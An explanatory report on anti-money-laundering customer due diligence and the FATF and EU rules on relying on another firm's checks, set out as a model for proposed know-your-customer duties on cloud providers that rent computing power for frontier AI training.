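# Relying on foreign customer checks: anti-money-laundering rules as a model for cloud computing providers

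## What customer due diligence is, and why it is proposed for cloud providers

Customer due diligence (CDD) is the set of checks that anti-money-laundering law requires banks and some other firms to make on their customers. A bank must establish who a customer is, who owns or controls it, and what it wants from the bank, and must then monitor how it uses its account. Bankers often call these checks "know your customer", or KYC. The checks make it harder to move criminal money under a false name or through a company with no known owner, and they leave records that investigators can use.

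The law also lets a bank use the initial checks that another regulated firm, sometimes in another country, has already made on the same customer, instead of repeating them. This is called reliance, and the bank is still responsible to its own supervisor if those checks are inadequate. Since 2023, researchers have proposed similar customer checks for companies that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence. These companies also sell across borders, which raises the question of reliance for them too.

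### Four checks on one company

The international standard for these checks is Recommendation 10 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. It requires a bank to (a) identify the customer and verify its identity, (b) identify the beneficial owner, (c) understand the purpose of the relationship and (d) monitor the relationship for as long as it lasts. Suppose a company in Rotterdam that makes translation software applies for a business account at a bank in Frankfurt.

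The bank first identifies the company by collecting its name, legal form, registered address and list of directors. It then verifies these details against a source the company does not control, in this case an extract from the Dutch trade register. The director who signs the application must show her passport and prove that she may act for the company.

The beneficial owner is always a natural person, the one who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Suppose a Luxembourg holding company owns 70 per cent of the software company's shares. The bank has to look through the holding company and finds that a brother and sister each own half of it, so each has an indirect stake of 35 per cent in the software company. Many countries set the threshold at about 25 per cent, so both siblings count as beneficial owners. The employees who hold the other 30 per cent in small lots do not, unless one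 of them controls the company in another way, such as through a right to appoint the board. Recommendation 10 is a little less strict about beneficial owners than about the customer itself, because it requires the bank only to take reasonable measures to verify who the owners are.

Next the bank asks what the account is for. The company says it expects to receive about €200,000 a month in licence fees from publishers and to pay salaries and suppliers. The bank can then compare later payments with this answer.

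Eight months later, €3 million arrives from a construction firm in a country where the company has no customers, and most of it leaves the next day. The passport and the register extract are still valid, so the bank can see that something is odd only by comparing the payment with the stated purpose. It asks for an explanation, and if it suspects a crime, it reports the matter to the national authority that collects such reports. Monitoring also includes updating the file, for example when the siblings sell their shares.

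Reliance concerns only the initial checks, (a) to (c). The monitoring stays with the bank that runs the account and sees the payments.

### A standard without the force of law

The FATF, which the Group of Seven set up in 1989, now covers money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons proliferation. It adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026. FATF (2012) presents them as an international standard that countries should implement "through measures adapted to their particular circumstances".

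FATF Recommendations become binding only when a country writes them into its own law. The Frankfurt bank must follow German and EU rules, while an American bank must follow the Bank Secrecy Act and its regulations. Each Recommendation therefore has many national versions, which supervisors enforce with varying rigor. Anyone who relies on a foreign check is relying on that country's version of the rule and on its supervisor to enforce it.

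The FATF can inspect countries and publish its findings. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries examine whether a country's laws match the Recommendations and work in practice. Even the largest financial centres are evaluated. The FATF's plenary meeting of October 2026 adopted evaluation reports on the United States and Mexico, for publication in December, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Results are uneven across the world. Giles Thomson, the FATF's president, said at the same meeting that 84 per cent of the assessed outcomes in the least developed countries were rated as having low effectiveness.

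The FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists, which National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains for American banks. The "grey list" names countries that have strategic deficiencies but have committed to fixing them under a plan with a timetable. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco came off it in October 2026, after each had completed its plan and FATF assessors had visited. The "black list" held Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF asks banks everywhere to apply enhanced due diligence, meaning deeper checks than usual, for all three, and also asks governments to take countermeasures for Iran and North Korea.

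These lists have no direct legal force either. According to National Law Review, grey-listing does not by itself oblige an American bank to look harder at every customer with a link to the country. But a US bank that holds accounts for foreign banks must assess the anti-money-laundering regime and supervision in each foreign bank's home country, and a listing counts against the country in that assessment. The presence of Bulgaria, an EU member state, on the grey list until October 2026 is also a reason not to treat membership of a well-regulated bloc as proof of good supervision.

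### What it means to rent computing power

Training a large AI model takes many specialised chips working together in one place. The chips, and the building, power and cooling they need, cost so much that developers often rent instead of buying. The customer runs its own software and data remotely on machines in someone else's data centre and pays for the time. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service, or simply the cloud, and a company that sells it is a compute provider. Some providers also sell through resellers, which supply the capacity to their own customers.

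Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, described what such a provider can see. It bills for machines by anything from the second to the month, so it knows which chips a customer has had, how many and for how long. It does not normally look at the customer's code or data. The billing records are still enough for an estimate of how much computation the customer could have done:

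total operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

Heim and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34 per cent of their peak speed. A US executive order of 2023 (since revoked) required developers to report training runs at that level. The estimate is somewhat high, because at a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Either way, an order of that size would attract notice.

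Some of the largest developers own their data centres, and others have close financial ties to one provider. A duty on providers that covered only arm's-length customers would miss these developers, so Heim and colleagues wanted the duty to cover a company's internal use of its own machines too.

### The proposal to check compute customers

The proposal for a banking-style scheme aimed at frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, began with *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). Heim, Egan and others widened the scheme in a second paper the next year. A 2021 presidential order had already told the US Department of Commerce to make cloud providers verify their customers, as a measure against cyberattacks, and Microsoft had called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI.

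Egan and Heim proposed customer checks partly to close a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were. Egan and Heim opposed banning such rentals outright because they thought Chinese customers would move to other suppliers, and the United States would lose business and know less about what those customers were doing. They also thought rented access was easier to control than hardware, since a provider can cut off a customer at any time but can't take back an exported chip. Their second reason for proposing checks was that governments had no dependable way of knowing who was training the most powerful models, at home or abroad.

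The duties would fall on providers with enough chips to train a frontier model, and would apply to customers whose total computation reached a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold and finish their checks before a customer crossed it. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either very little computing power or an enormous amount.

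The threshold would have needed to change over time, as Egan and Heim intended. In 2023 it would have covered a handful of models. They expected training requirements to keep doubling every six to twelve months, which is an 8- to 64-fold increase over three years. A threshold fixed at GPT-4's level would by now cover many more customers and so require more repeated checks.

The checks closely follow those used in banking. A provider would collect a company's proof of incorporation, registered office, directors and tax number, and check them against government registries. It would record the name, date of birth, nationality and home address of each beneficial owner. It would ask in general terms what the computing power was for, and look into anyone the customer planned to sublet it to. Afterwards it would watch for use that didn't match what the customer had declared, such as a pattern suggesting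 that a customer who had said it would only run a finished model was training a new one.

Providers would keep records on every customer above the threshold but report to the government only those that fitted a "high-risk" profile. The suggested signs of high risk include a place on a US sanctions or export-control list, owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, a request for far more computing power than the leading models need, and a base in a country on the FATF's black list. Several of the suggested signs, such as an internet address in a suspect country, prove little on their own, and some are specific to the United States. A provider in Tokyo that had checked a customer thoroughly under Japanese law might not have checked the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that US firms need a licence to supply with certain goods.

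Egan and Heim treated banking as both a model and a warning. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored them until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Customers also learned to split large cash transactions into sums below the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. A developer could do much the same by spreading a training run over several providers. The checks are also expensive, and Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms spent $274.1 billion worldwide on financial-crime compliance in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. But they expected the burden on cloud providers to be light because few customers would be covered.

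Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for cloud providers, which would keep records, verify customers, secure the models in their data centres, and enforce the rules by refusing or withdrawing access. The Department of Commerce had already proposed a rule requiring US providers and their foreign resellers to run a Customer Identification Program, a written procedure for identifying customers. That rule would cover only foreign customers, and Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic developers of frontier models.

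Heim and colleagues judged identity checks at this scale likely to be feasible, with caveats. Customers can falsify much of what they tell a provider about themselves, though the record of which machines they rented is very hard to alter. The researchers thought a well-funded customer determined to hide its identity might require methods that banks reserve for their riskiest clients, such as commissioning an intelligence report on the customer's owners.

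### One customer, several providers

Both papers call for other countries to adopt matching rules, since customers could otherwise move to countries without them. Egan and Heim wanted an intergovernmental body for compute, modelled on the FATF. Heim and colleagues repeated the idea but doubted that governments' interests would align as closely as they do on fighting organised crime, because some countries may see light regulation as a way to attract investment. They also suggested that a US provider might report on a customer from an allied country to that country's government, provided the two governments exchanged some information.

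Suppose several countries do impose such duties, and the software company in Rotterdam trains a large model of its own, renting chips from an American provider, then a French one, then a Japanese one. Must each provider ask for the same incorporation papers and trace the same two siblings through the same holding company, or may the French and Japanese providers rely on the check the American one has already made?

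The international proposals in the two papers would not permit one provider to rely on another's customer check, or determine who is responsible if that check was wrong. A FATF for compute would bring national rules closer together, and reporting to an allied government would change who receives the information. The papers also propose that providers share information to catch customers who split up their training runs, but this would add to each provider's own checks without replacing any of them. Banking law both permits reliance and assigns responsibility for errors, so the comparison has to draw on the banking rules directly.

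## Reliance under FATF Recommendation 17, and the arrangements it is confused with

The FATF's Recommendation 17 is the international rule on reliance. It allows countries to let a bank use another firm's checks for elements (a) to (c) of customer due diligence, but the bank keeps "ultimate responsibility" for them. The rule also sets four conditions and makes an exception for firms in the same financial group. The CFATF's *Recommendation 17*, published by the FATF's Caribbean counterpart, reprints the rule with its Interpretive Note, which the FATF counts as part of its standards.

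Suppose a company in Singapore makes navigation instruments for ships and has used the same Singapore bank for six years. It now wants an account at an unrelated bank in Paris to pay French suppliers and collect money from European shipyards. The Singapore bank has already identified the company and traced its owners, and the Paris bank wants to use that work instead of repeating it.

### A practice that countries may forbid

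A country can ban reliance and still comply fully with Recommendation 17. The Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, describes several partial bans in its guidelines chapter *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing* (2026). Some countries accept only checks by financial institutions, which excludes the lawyers and accountants whom the FATF would allow if they are under anti-money-laundering supervision. Others accept checks only from a firm that has its own relationship with the customer. This prohibits chains, in which the Paris bank would rely on a Singapore bank that had itself relied on a bank in Jakarta. Some do not accept checks by foreign firms at all. If France did this, the Paris bank would have to check the customer from scratch.

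Outside a reliance arrangement, the Paris bank can learn very little from the company's account in Singapore. The Basel Committee says a new bank may take some comfort when a customer's money arrives from an account in the customer's own name at another bank subject to the same CDD standard. But it says the new bank must still make its own checks and consider that the old bank may have asked the customer to leave because it suspected a crime.

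Recommendation 17 replaced Recommendation 9 of the FATF's 2003 edition, which already permitted reliance and contained the rule on responsibility and most of the conditions. The 2012 revision added the exception for financial groups and required countries to consider country risk, instead of referring to countries that did not adequately apply the FATF's standards. It also expanded the Interpretive Note, which had excluded outsourcing without explaining how it differed from reliance. The change to the standards that the FATF (2026) announced in June concerned a different rule, Recommendation 6 on sanctions.

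### The conditions, and the likely reasons for them

Recommendation 17 states its conditions without giving reasons, though most of the reasons are easy to reconstruct.

The Paris bank may rely on the third party only for the initial checks on identity, beneficial owners and the purpose of the relationship. It must do the monitoring itself, since only it will see the payments. The Basel Committee adds that a relying bank must still understand what activity to expect, judge whether the customer is high-risk and decide whether a transaction is suspicious.

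The purpose of the account is harder to take from another bank's file than the company's name and owners, which are the same in both cities. The Singapore bank's file records why the company wanted an account in Singapore, perhaps to pay local wages and rent, and may contain nothing about French suppliers or European shipyards. When the Singapore bank introduces the company to the Paris bank, it could ask why the company wants an account in Paris, and Recommendation 17 covers such introductions. Otherwise the Paris bank will have to ask, even if the rule allows it to rely on the Singapore bank.

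The relying firm must "immediately obtain the necessary information" on all three elements. When the relationship begins, the Paris bank needs the company's name, the names of the owners and the stated purpose in its own records, not just a note that a bank in Singapore knows who the customer is.

The relying bank needs the customer's details to do the work that remains its own. It has to screen a new customer's name against lists of known or suspected terrorists before it opens the account, and it has to know the account's purpose to check whether payments fit it. The Basel Committee's advice on customers that one bank refers to another adds that the relying bank may have to report the customer's details to the authorities if a transaction looks suspicious.

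**Documents on request.** The condition for documents is looser. The Paris bank must take "adequate steps" to satisfy itself that the Singapore bank will supply copies of the director's passport and the company register extract on request and without delay, but it does not have to hold those copies on the first day. A supervisor or criminal investigator may want to see the evidence years later, and they will ask the Paris bank for it.

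The Singapore bank can keep its promise to provide copies only if it still has the file and is legally free to send it. Under the Basel guidelines, banks should keep customer records for at least five years after a relationship ends. If the company closes its Singapore account next year, the Singapore bank could be free to destroy the file five years later, while the Paris account is still open, so a careful Paris bank would collect the copies before then. Secrecy laws can prevent the transfer even sooner. The Basel Committee notes that some jurisdictions still restrict banks from sending customers' names and balances across borders, even to their own head offices.

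**A regulated firm with working procedures.** An authority must regulate, supervise or monitor the Singapore bank's customer checks and record-keeping, and the bank must have measures in place to comply with the requirements. The Paris bank has to satisfy itself on both points. It can check a public register to see whether the Singapore bank has a licence, but it will find it much harder to establish from Paris whether the bank's staff actually look through holding companies to find the owners.

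Recommendation 17 depends heavily on this condition. The Paris bank did not choose the Singapore bank's procedures and cannot correct them, so it relies on a public supervisor to have made them adequate. The Basel Committee asks for more than the FATF's "regulated, supervised or monitored". Supervision of the relied-on firm should be as comprehensive as supervision of the relying bank, and identification requirements should be comparable, although national law may call for compensating controls where they are not. The relying bank should also get a written agreement, take account of any public enforcement action against the other firm, and consider ending the arrangement if the checks prove inadequate.

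The Basel guidelines also call for periodic reviews, for which the relying bank should obtain all the customer information and documents and assess the checks behind them. A Paris bank that did this for every customer would save little work, because its own staff would eventually read the whole file. It could still open the account sooner and spare the company from filling in the same forms twice. The FATF's text requires less, so the value of reliance to a bank depends a good deal on whether its supervisor follows the FATF or Basel.

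**Country risk.** The last condition applies to governments. When France, for example, decides which countries a relied-on firm may be located in, it should "have regard to" the available information on country risk. There is plenty of such information, including the new evaluation of Singapore that the FATF (2026) conducted jointly with its Asia-Pacific counterpart and adopted in February.

A bank can inspect another bank's procedures, but it is poorly placed to judge a foreign supervisor and has a commercial interest in a favourable answer. This is probably why the state decides which countries are acceptable. The FATF sets no minimum score and keeps no list of acceptable countries. States must have regard to country risk, but they may still accept it. Two governments could therefore read the same evaluation of Singapore, reach opposite conclusions, and both comply with Recommendation 17.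 EU law gives France less freedom, as the next section explains.

If French law accepts checks done in Singapore and the other conditions are met, the Paris bank can rely on the Singapore bank's checks to open the account. The Paris bank then monitors the payments itself and is responsible to its French supervisor if those checks are inadequate.

### Outsourcing: the Singapore bank follows the Paris bank's manual

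If the Paris bank instead paid the Singapore bank to check the company using the Paris bank's manual and forms, Recommendation 17 would not apply, because its Interpretive Note excludes outsourcing and agency. The note distinguishes these from reliance by whose procedures the checker applies, who controls the work, and whether the checker has its own relationship with the customer.

The difference in procedures can change what the file contains. Suppose the Paris bank's manual requires staff to trace every shareholder with more than 10 per cent of a company, while the Singapore bank normally traces only those with more than 25 per cent. Under reliance, the Paris bank receives a file naming only the larger shareholders and must trace the others itself if it wants to know about them. Under outsourcing, the Singapore bank must apply the 10 per cent threshold because it is doing the Paris bank's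 check.

A bank therefore has more control over a contractor that does its checks than over a firm whose checks it relies on. It can inspect the contractor's work, find a mistake in how the contractor verifies passports and order it to change the method. With a firm it relies on, the bank can request documents, ask questions and stop relying on the firm, but it can't tell the firm how to check its own customers.

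The relationship test is weaker than the other two. Under the Interpretive Note, a relied-on firm will "usually" have its own relationship with the customer. The Singapore bank has one in both versions of the example, so anyone using this test alone would mistake the outsourced check for reliance. The lack of a separate relationship is stronger evidence. If a verification company has met the customer only because the Paris bank sent it, there is no independent check to rely on, and the arrangement is almost certainly outsourcing.

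The bank in Paris remains responsible for the checks under both reliance and outsourcing. A contract does not distinguish them either, because the Basel Committee expects a written agreement for reliance too.

The classification matters because the safeguards differ. A contractor need not be under anti-money-laundering supervision, and the Basel Committee observes that countries usually place fewer restrictions on who may act as a bank's agent. Banks routinely use deposit brokers, mortgage brokers and solicitors in this role, but the bank has to manage their work closely. Its contract should require the agent to apply the bank's own rules, check original documents where those rules call for them, follow set procedures for customers who are not present, and keep the information confidential. The bank should audit the results periodically and decide in advance which failures will lead it to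 act.

A bank can therefore rely on a firm it doesn't control because that firm is publicly supervised, and it can outsource checks to a contractor that may be unsupervised because the bank controls the contractor. If a firm is unsupervised and follows its own procedures, a bank that accepts its checks meets the conditions for neither reliance nor outsourcing, however good the checks are.

### A financial group: the two banks have the same parent

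In the original case, the Singapore bank checked the company under its own procedures and for its own purposes. If one parent company based in Singapore owned both banks, Recommendation 17 would allow the authorities to relax the conditions.

They may do so only if the whole group applies the FATF's rules on customer checks, record-keeping and politically exposed persons (people whose prominent public positions carry a higher risk of corruption), and runs a group-wide programme against money laundering. A competent authority must also supervise these measures at group level to check that they work. The authorities may then treat the conditions on documents and regulated status as met through the group's programme. They may also decide that country risk does not rule out reliance if the group's policies adequately mitigate it.

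Two requirements still apply. The Paris bank must obtain the information about the company immediately, and it has ultimate responsibility for the checks. The authorities, rather than the group, decide whether the relaxation applies. Under the Interpretive Note, this involves both the home authority, in this example Singapore's, which should understand the group's policies as a whole, and the host authority in France, where the Paris bank operates.

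Treating a group differently makes sense because the parent can impose one standard on both banks, send its auditors to either, and order the Singapore office to release a file. An unrelated bank in Paris could do none of these. The Basel Committee is a little more cautious than the FATF. It still wants banks to ensure that its ordinary criteria for reliance are in place within a group, though it accepts that countries may waive the assessment of country risk.

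That waiver is the most far-reaching part of the exception. Suppose the group also has a subsidiary in a country with poor supervision, and France would not accept checks by an unrelated bank there. The Paris bank could still rely on the subsidiary's checks if the authorities agreed, because the group's standards take the place of the country's. The safeguard then depends on the parent's ability to enforce its standards abroad. Local law may prevent this, for example by barring the subsidiary from sharing customer records. The FATF expects a group in that position to apply additional measures and inform its home supervisor, which can ultimately ask it to close the foreign operation.

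Reliance and outsourcing are also harder to tell apart within a group. Two subsidiaries may use the same manual, so knowing whose procedures the checker applied helps little. It matters more whether the Singapore bank checked the company as its own customer or because the Paris bank asked it to.

### Correspondent banking: the company stays in Singapore

In the last variation, the two banks are unrelated again and the company never opens an account in Paris. It tells the Singapore bank to pay a supplier in Marseille in euros, and the Singapore bank does so through its euro account at the Paris bank. The Paris bank is now the correspondent, and its customer is the Singapore bank, called the respondent.

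Recommendation 13 covers such relationships across borders. According to the FATF's *Guidance on correspondent banking services* (2016), the Paris bank must apply the ordinary checks of Recommendation 10 to the Singapore bank, including its beneficial owners. It must also understand the Singapore bank's business and what kinds of customer will use the account, find out about its reputation and any past investigation for money laundering, and assess the quality of its supervision and controls. The relationship needs approval from senior managers in Paris, who must refuse it if the Singapore bank is a shell bank, meaning one with no physical presence in the country that licensed it and no affiliation with a supervised financial group.

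None of this requires the Paris bank to check the company. The FATF stressed this because some banks believed they had a duty to "know your customer's customer". It considered this misunderstanding one cause of de-risking, in which banks cut off whole countries or classes of customer to avoid risk instead of managing it.

Correspondent banking differs from reliance in what the Paris bank must check. When the company opens an account in Paris, the Paris bank has a legal duty to check the company, and reliance lets it use someone else's work to fulfil that duty. The Paris bank has no such duty when the company only sends a payment through the Singapore bank. It depends on the Singapore bank's diligence in both cases, but Recommendation 17 requires it to have this particular company's details at the outset, while under Recommendation 13 it assesses the Singapore bank's general system for checking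 customers.

The Paris bank may still learn something about the company. It has to monitor the account, and if a payment looks unusual it can send the Singapore bank a request for information, asking, for example, how long the company has been a customer, who owns it, where its money comes from and why it is paying this supplier. In practice the Paris bank usually sends the request after the payment has gone through, so the answers are more useful for reporting a suspicious transaction and watching for similar ones than for stopping the first.

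The Singapore bank may also let smaller banks in the region make payments through its account in Paris, an arrangement known as nested correspondent banking. This is common and generally legitimate, since a small bank may have no other way to reach the euro payment system. The Paris bank is then two banks away from the person who sends the money. The Singapore bank should disclose that such arrangements exist, but the Basel Committee does not require it to list them. The Paris bank has to judge how well the Singapore bank oversees the smaller banks.

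Reliance can also occur within correspondent banking, which may explain some of the confusion between them. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt already serves the Singapore bank as a correspondent. Where the law permits, the Paris bank may rely on the Frankfurt bank's checks of the Singapore bank, under much the same conditions as for any other customer. Those checks cover the Singapore bank, as the respondent, but not the company in Singapore or anyone else who sends money through the bank.

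A payable-through account is a type of correspondent account that comes much closer to reliance on checks of the end customer. It lets the company use the Singapore bank's account in Paris directly, writing cheques on it and paying money in. The Paris bank then needs procedures for identifying who is using the account. It must also satisfy itself that the Singapore bank has made sufficient checks on every customer with direct access and can supply any of those customers' details on request. Both the FATF and the Basel Committee call for closer monitoring of these accounts than of ordinary correspondent accounts.

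To the company, a payable-through account may look nearly the same as an account of its own, but the Paris bank's duties differ. If the company is its customer, the Paris bank must immediately obtain information on the company's identity, owners and purpose, even when it relies on the Singapore bank for all three. If the company only uses the Singapore bank's account, the Singapore bank is the customer, and the full file on the company can stay in Singapore until the Paris bank asks for it.

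## How EU law decides which foreign checks count

Recommendation 17 lets each government decide which countries its banks may accept customer checks from. Under a 2005 directive, the EU's member states tried to decide this together by agreeing a list of "equivalent" countries, meaning those whose rules and supervision they judged close enough to their own for checks made there to count. EU law no longer uses an approved list. Under a regulation that applies from 10 July 2027, each bank judges whether a foreign firm's checks meet the standard, and the European Commission names the countries from which banks may not normally accept checks.

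### The list of equivalent countries

The European Union's *Directive 2005/60/EC* (2005) treated checks made in other member states differently from checks made elsewhere. A member state could forbid firms from relying on other firms' checks. But if it let them rely on its own banks, it also had to let them accept checks by banks in other member states, even if those banks had used different documents. France could not then reject a German bank's check on the ground that it used a document accepted under German rules but not French ones. This mutual recognition was an agreement between governments, so a bank in Paris did not have to judge German law.

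For its checks to count, a firm outside the EU had to be subject to mandatory professional registration, and its country had to impose requirements "equivalent" to those of the directive. Mondaq's *Getting out of Europe* points out that neither the directive nor the British regulations that implemented it defined "equivalent". The directive was also vague about who should decide whether a country's requirements were equivalent. Member states had to inform one another and the Commission when they considered that a country qualified. The Commission could only rule countries out, and when it did, every member state had to prohibit reliance on firms there.

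The Commission had no mandate to draw up a list of approved countries, so the member states agreed one among themselves in a Brussels committee. *Circular 2/2012 (GW)* (2012), from Germany's financial supervisor BaFin, gives the twelve jurisdictions on the list in February 2012: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil, Japan, South Korea, Hong Kong, Singapore, India, Switzerland, South Africa and Australia. Some French and Dutch overseas territories also counted. Member states could choose to recognise Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man as well, and Germany did.

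A place on the list depended on agreement among the member states as well as on a country's rules. The member states dropped Russia that February, and the only reason BaFin mentions is that they could not agree to keep it.

The list created only a presumption. The member states' text of June 2012 still required firms to assess the risk of each relationship, and it allowed the member states to revise the list in light of public evaluations by bodies such as the FATF and the International Monetary Fund (published by Romania's anti-money-laundering office, ONPCSB, as *Înțelegerea Comună a Statelor Membre UE privind țările terțe echivalente*, 2012).

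Each country then gave the list its own legal effect. Spain adopted the twelve names by official resolution (Sepblac, *Resolution of 10 August 2012*). In Germany, an amendment in force from December 2011 made the list only an indicator, so banks also had to consider the circumstances of each case. British firms built their own models of country risk and did not have to treat the list as definitive, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Dynamic uncertainty*. Banks in Madrid and London could therefore reach different conclusions about the same country under the same directive.

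The EU's supervisory authorities for banking, securities and insurance (EBA, ESMA and EIOPA) surveyed these differences in their *Report on the legal and regulatory provisions and supervisory expectations* (2012). Fifteen member states had put a list of equivalent countries into legislation, and in three more the supervisor had issued one by regulation. Six had no binding list and left the decision to each firm. The survey covered a different use of equivalence, which allowed a bank to make lighter checks when its customer was itself a financial institution. But the question of who should judge a foreign country was the same, and the authorities saw problems both with binding lists and with leaving the decision to firms.

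They thought that firms might lack the "skills, knowledge and business incentives" to judge a foreign system objectively and keep that judgement current. A list in legislation avoided this problem but was slow to change when a country's system improved or worsened. It could also discourage firms from considering the risk of individual customers, since the country already had official approval. Incentives matter most for reliance, because a bank that finds a country's rules inadequate has to do the customer checks itself or lose the customer.

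In the same month, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2012) reviewed the whole directive. Respondents to the review had asked for several clarifications of the ordinary customer checks, and the Commission said it might consider, among other changes, clarifying the duties of both parties to a reliance arrangement.

### From accepted countries to excluded ones

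The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/849* (2015) replaced the 2005 directive and remains the basis of national law until July 2027. Its Articles 25 to 29 cover reliance and do not provide for a list of accepted countries. A relied-on firm, wherever it is, must apply checks, keep records and be supervised in a way consistent with the directive. Member states must prohibit reliance on firms in "high-risk third countries", which are non-EU countries that the Commission has identified as having strategic deficiencies in their defences against money laundering. They may exempt the branches and majority-owned subsidiaries of EU firms there if these fully comply with the group's policies.

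The main consequence of a listing is that firms must make enhanced checks, and it entails no sanctions, according to *Answer given by Ms McGuinness on behalf of the European Commission*, a reply to the European Parliament. Kenya, for example, is on the list. A bank in Paris may still open an account for a company in Nairobi after making enhanced checks, but it may not rely on an identity check made by an unrelated Nairobi bank.

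The Commission starts from the FATF's lists and can add other countries. It based its first list, in July 2016, on the FATF's, and in 2018 it adopted a method that included its own assessments. In March 2019 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, unanimously rejected a draft list of 23 countries (Europa.ba, 2019). It objected that the process was not transparent and did not respect the affected countries' right to be heard. The Commission revised its method the next year. In April 2024 the European Parliament opposed removing the United Arab Emirates from the list, which held up all updates until June 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission updates list of high-risk EU countries*. So the list of excluded countries also depends on political agreement, much as the list of accepted countries did.

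The EU's list of high-risk third countries has included 26 jurisdictions since January 2026, according to the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*. One of them is Russia, which is on neither FATF list. The Commission created a category for countries whose FATF membership is suspended, according to *EU Commission Delegated Acts on High-Risk Third Countries*, published by Malta's financial intelligence unit, the FIAU.

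The EU list also lags behind the FATF's. The FATF put Bolivia and the British Virgin Islands on its grey list in 2025, but the regulation adding them to the EU list (European Commission, 2026) took effect on 29 January 2026. Until then, the EU's ban on reliance did not cover firms in either place. Removals lag too. Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco left the grey list in October 2026 but were still on the Commission's published list on 22 November. The January 2026 changes also took South Africa off the high-risk list. The member states had counted it among the twelve equivalent jurisdictions in 2012, so a bank still following that list would have accepted checks from South Africa even while the Commission classed it as high-risk.

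A country's absence from the list is much weaker evidence than its presence. The Commission chose 132 jurisdictions to examine, partly for their economic ties to the EU and their importance as offshore financial centres, and gave 54 of them priority. The list leaves out countries the Commission never examined, as well as those it examined and found mediocre. Bulgaria could not have been listed, because the list covers only countries outside the EU. EU law treated a Bulgarian bank's checks the same as a Dutch bank's even while the FATF had Bulgaria on its grey list.

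### What the Paris bank must decide under the new regulation

Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will bind firms directly, without national legislation to implement it. The European Union's *Article 48 General provisions relating to reliance on other obliged entities* (2024) is the main rule on reliance. Obliged entities are the firms and professionals that EU law requires to check their customers, and the article allows them to rely on one another for the initial checks, inside or outside the EU. The earlier directives let each member state decide whether to permit this. On its face, the Regulation removes that choice, so France could not simply forbid its banks to use foreign checks.

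If the Singapore company that makes navigation instruments applies to the Paris bank in the autumn of 2027, the Paris bank must first establish that the Singapore bank applies customer checks and record-keeping rules equivalent to the Regulation's. Under Article 48, the test is whether the firm applies equivalent requirements, whereas in 2005 it was whether the foreign country imposed them. A Singapore bank that neglects a good law should therefore now fail, while one that follows a stricter standard than its own law demands could pass this part of the test.

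The Paris bank must also establish that an authority supervises the Singapore bank's compliance in a manner consistent with the EU's rules on supervision, which are in Chapter IV of an accompanying directive, (EU) 2024/1640. If that supervision falls short, the Paris bank can't rely on the Singapore bank's checks, however careful they are. The Paris bank must also take geographical risk into account, using factors in two annexes to the Regulation and any relevant information or guidance from the Commission, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) or other authorities. Article 48(2) does not specify how to weigh the factors or what level of risk is too high.

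Article 48(4) bars a bank from relying on any firm established in a country that the EU has identified under the Regulation's section on high-risk countries, regardless of the bank's own judgement. According to *Answer given by Ms Albuquerque on behalf of the European Commission*, the FATF's lists will remain the starting point for identifying these countries, and the extra checks and countermeasures will be tailored to each one. The ban on reliance, however, applies in full to every country identified under that section.

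An EU firm may still rely on its own branches and subsidiaries in a listed country if the group meets three conditions:

- The information comes only from an obliged entity in the same group.
- The group's policies, customer checks and record-keeping fully comply with the Regulation, or with equivalent rules in a country outside the EU.
- An authority supervises at group level whether the group puts these into effect.

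The exception covers only the branches and subsidiaries of an EU firm. A French bank can rely on checks by its subsidiary in Nairobi, but a Kenyan bank's subsidiary in Paris cannot rely on its parent's checks, even if the two share a manual and an audit department. This is probably because a parent can give its subsidiary orders, but not the other way around.

Outside the listed countries, Article 48(3) lets any group that meets these conditions satisfy the rules on reliance through its own group-wide policies. The FATF's standard leaves it to the authorities to decide whether a group may do this, whereas the Regulation sets the conditions in advance and its text does not require a separate decision for each group. Banks evidently still want more certainty. In June 2026 the Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL (2026), asked AMLA to state in its technical standards for groups that one group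 company may rely on another's work, arguing that the companies would otherwise duplicate it at considerable cost. AMLA finalised those standards on 1 October 2026 and sent them to the Commission for approval, according to Mondaq's *AMLA Finalises Three Sets Of Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026).

### Five working days and a written agreement

The European Union's *Article 49 Process of reliance on another obliged entity* (2024) also requires the Paris bank to obtain all the necessary information about the initial checks. It must make sure the Singapore bank will provide, on request, copies of the information that identifies the customer, the documents or other sources used to verify the identity of the customer and its beneficial owners, and whatever the Singapore bank recorded about the purpose of the relationship. The two banks must set the terms in a written agreement. Companies in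 the same group may use an internal procedure instead, if the group meets the conditions of Article 48(3).

Article 49 gives the relied-on firm at most five working days to supply requested documents. If the Paris bank asks for a copy of the director's passport on a Monday, it should arrive by the following Monday. The written agreement matters because an EU regulation is hard to enforce against a bank that operates only in Singapore. Under the agreement, the Singapore bank has its own obligation to deliver the documents.

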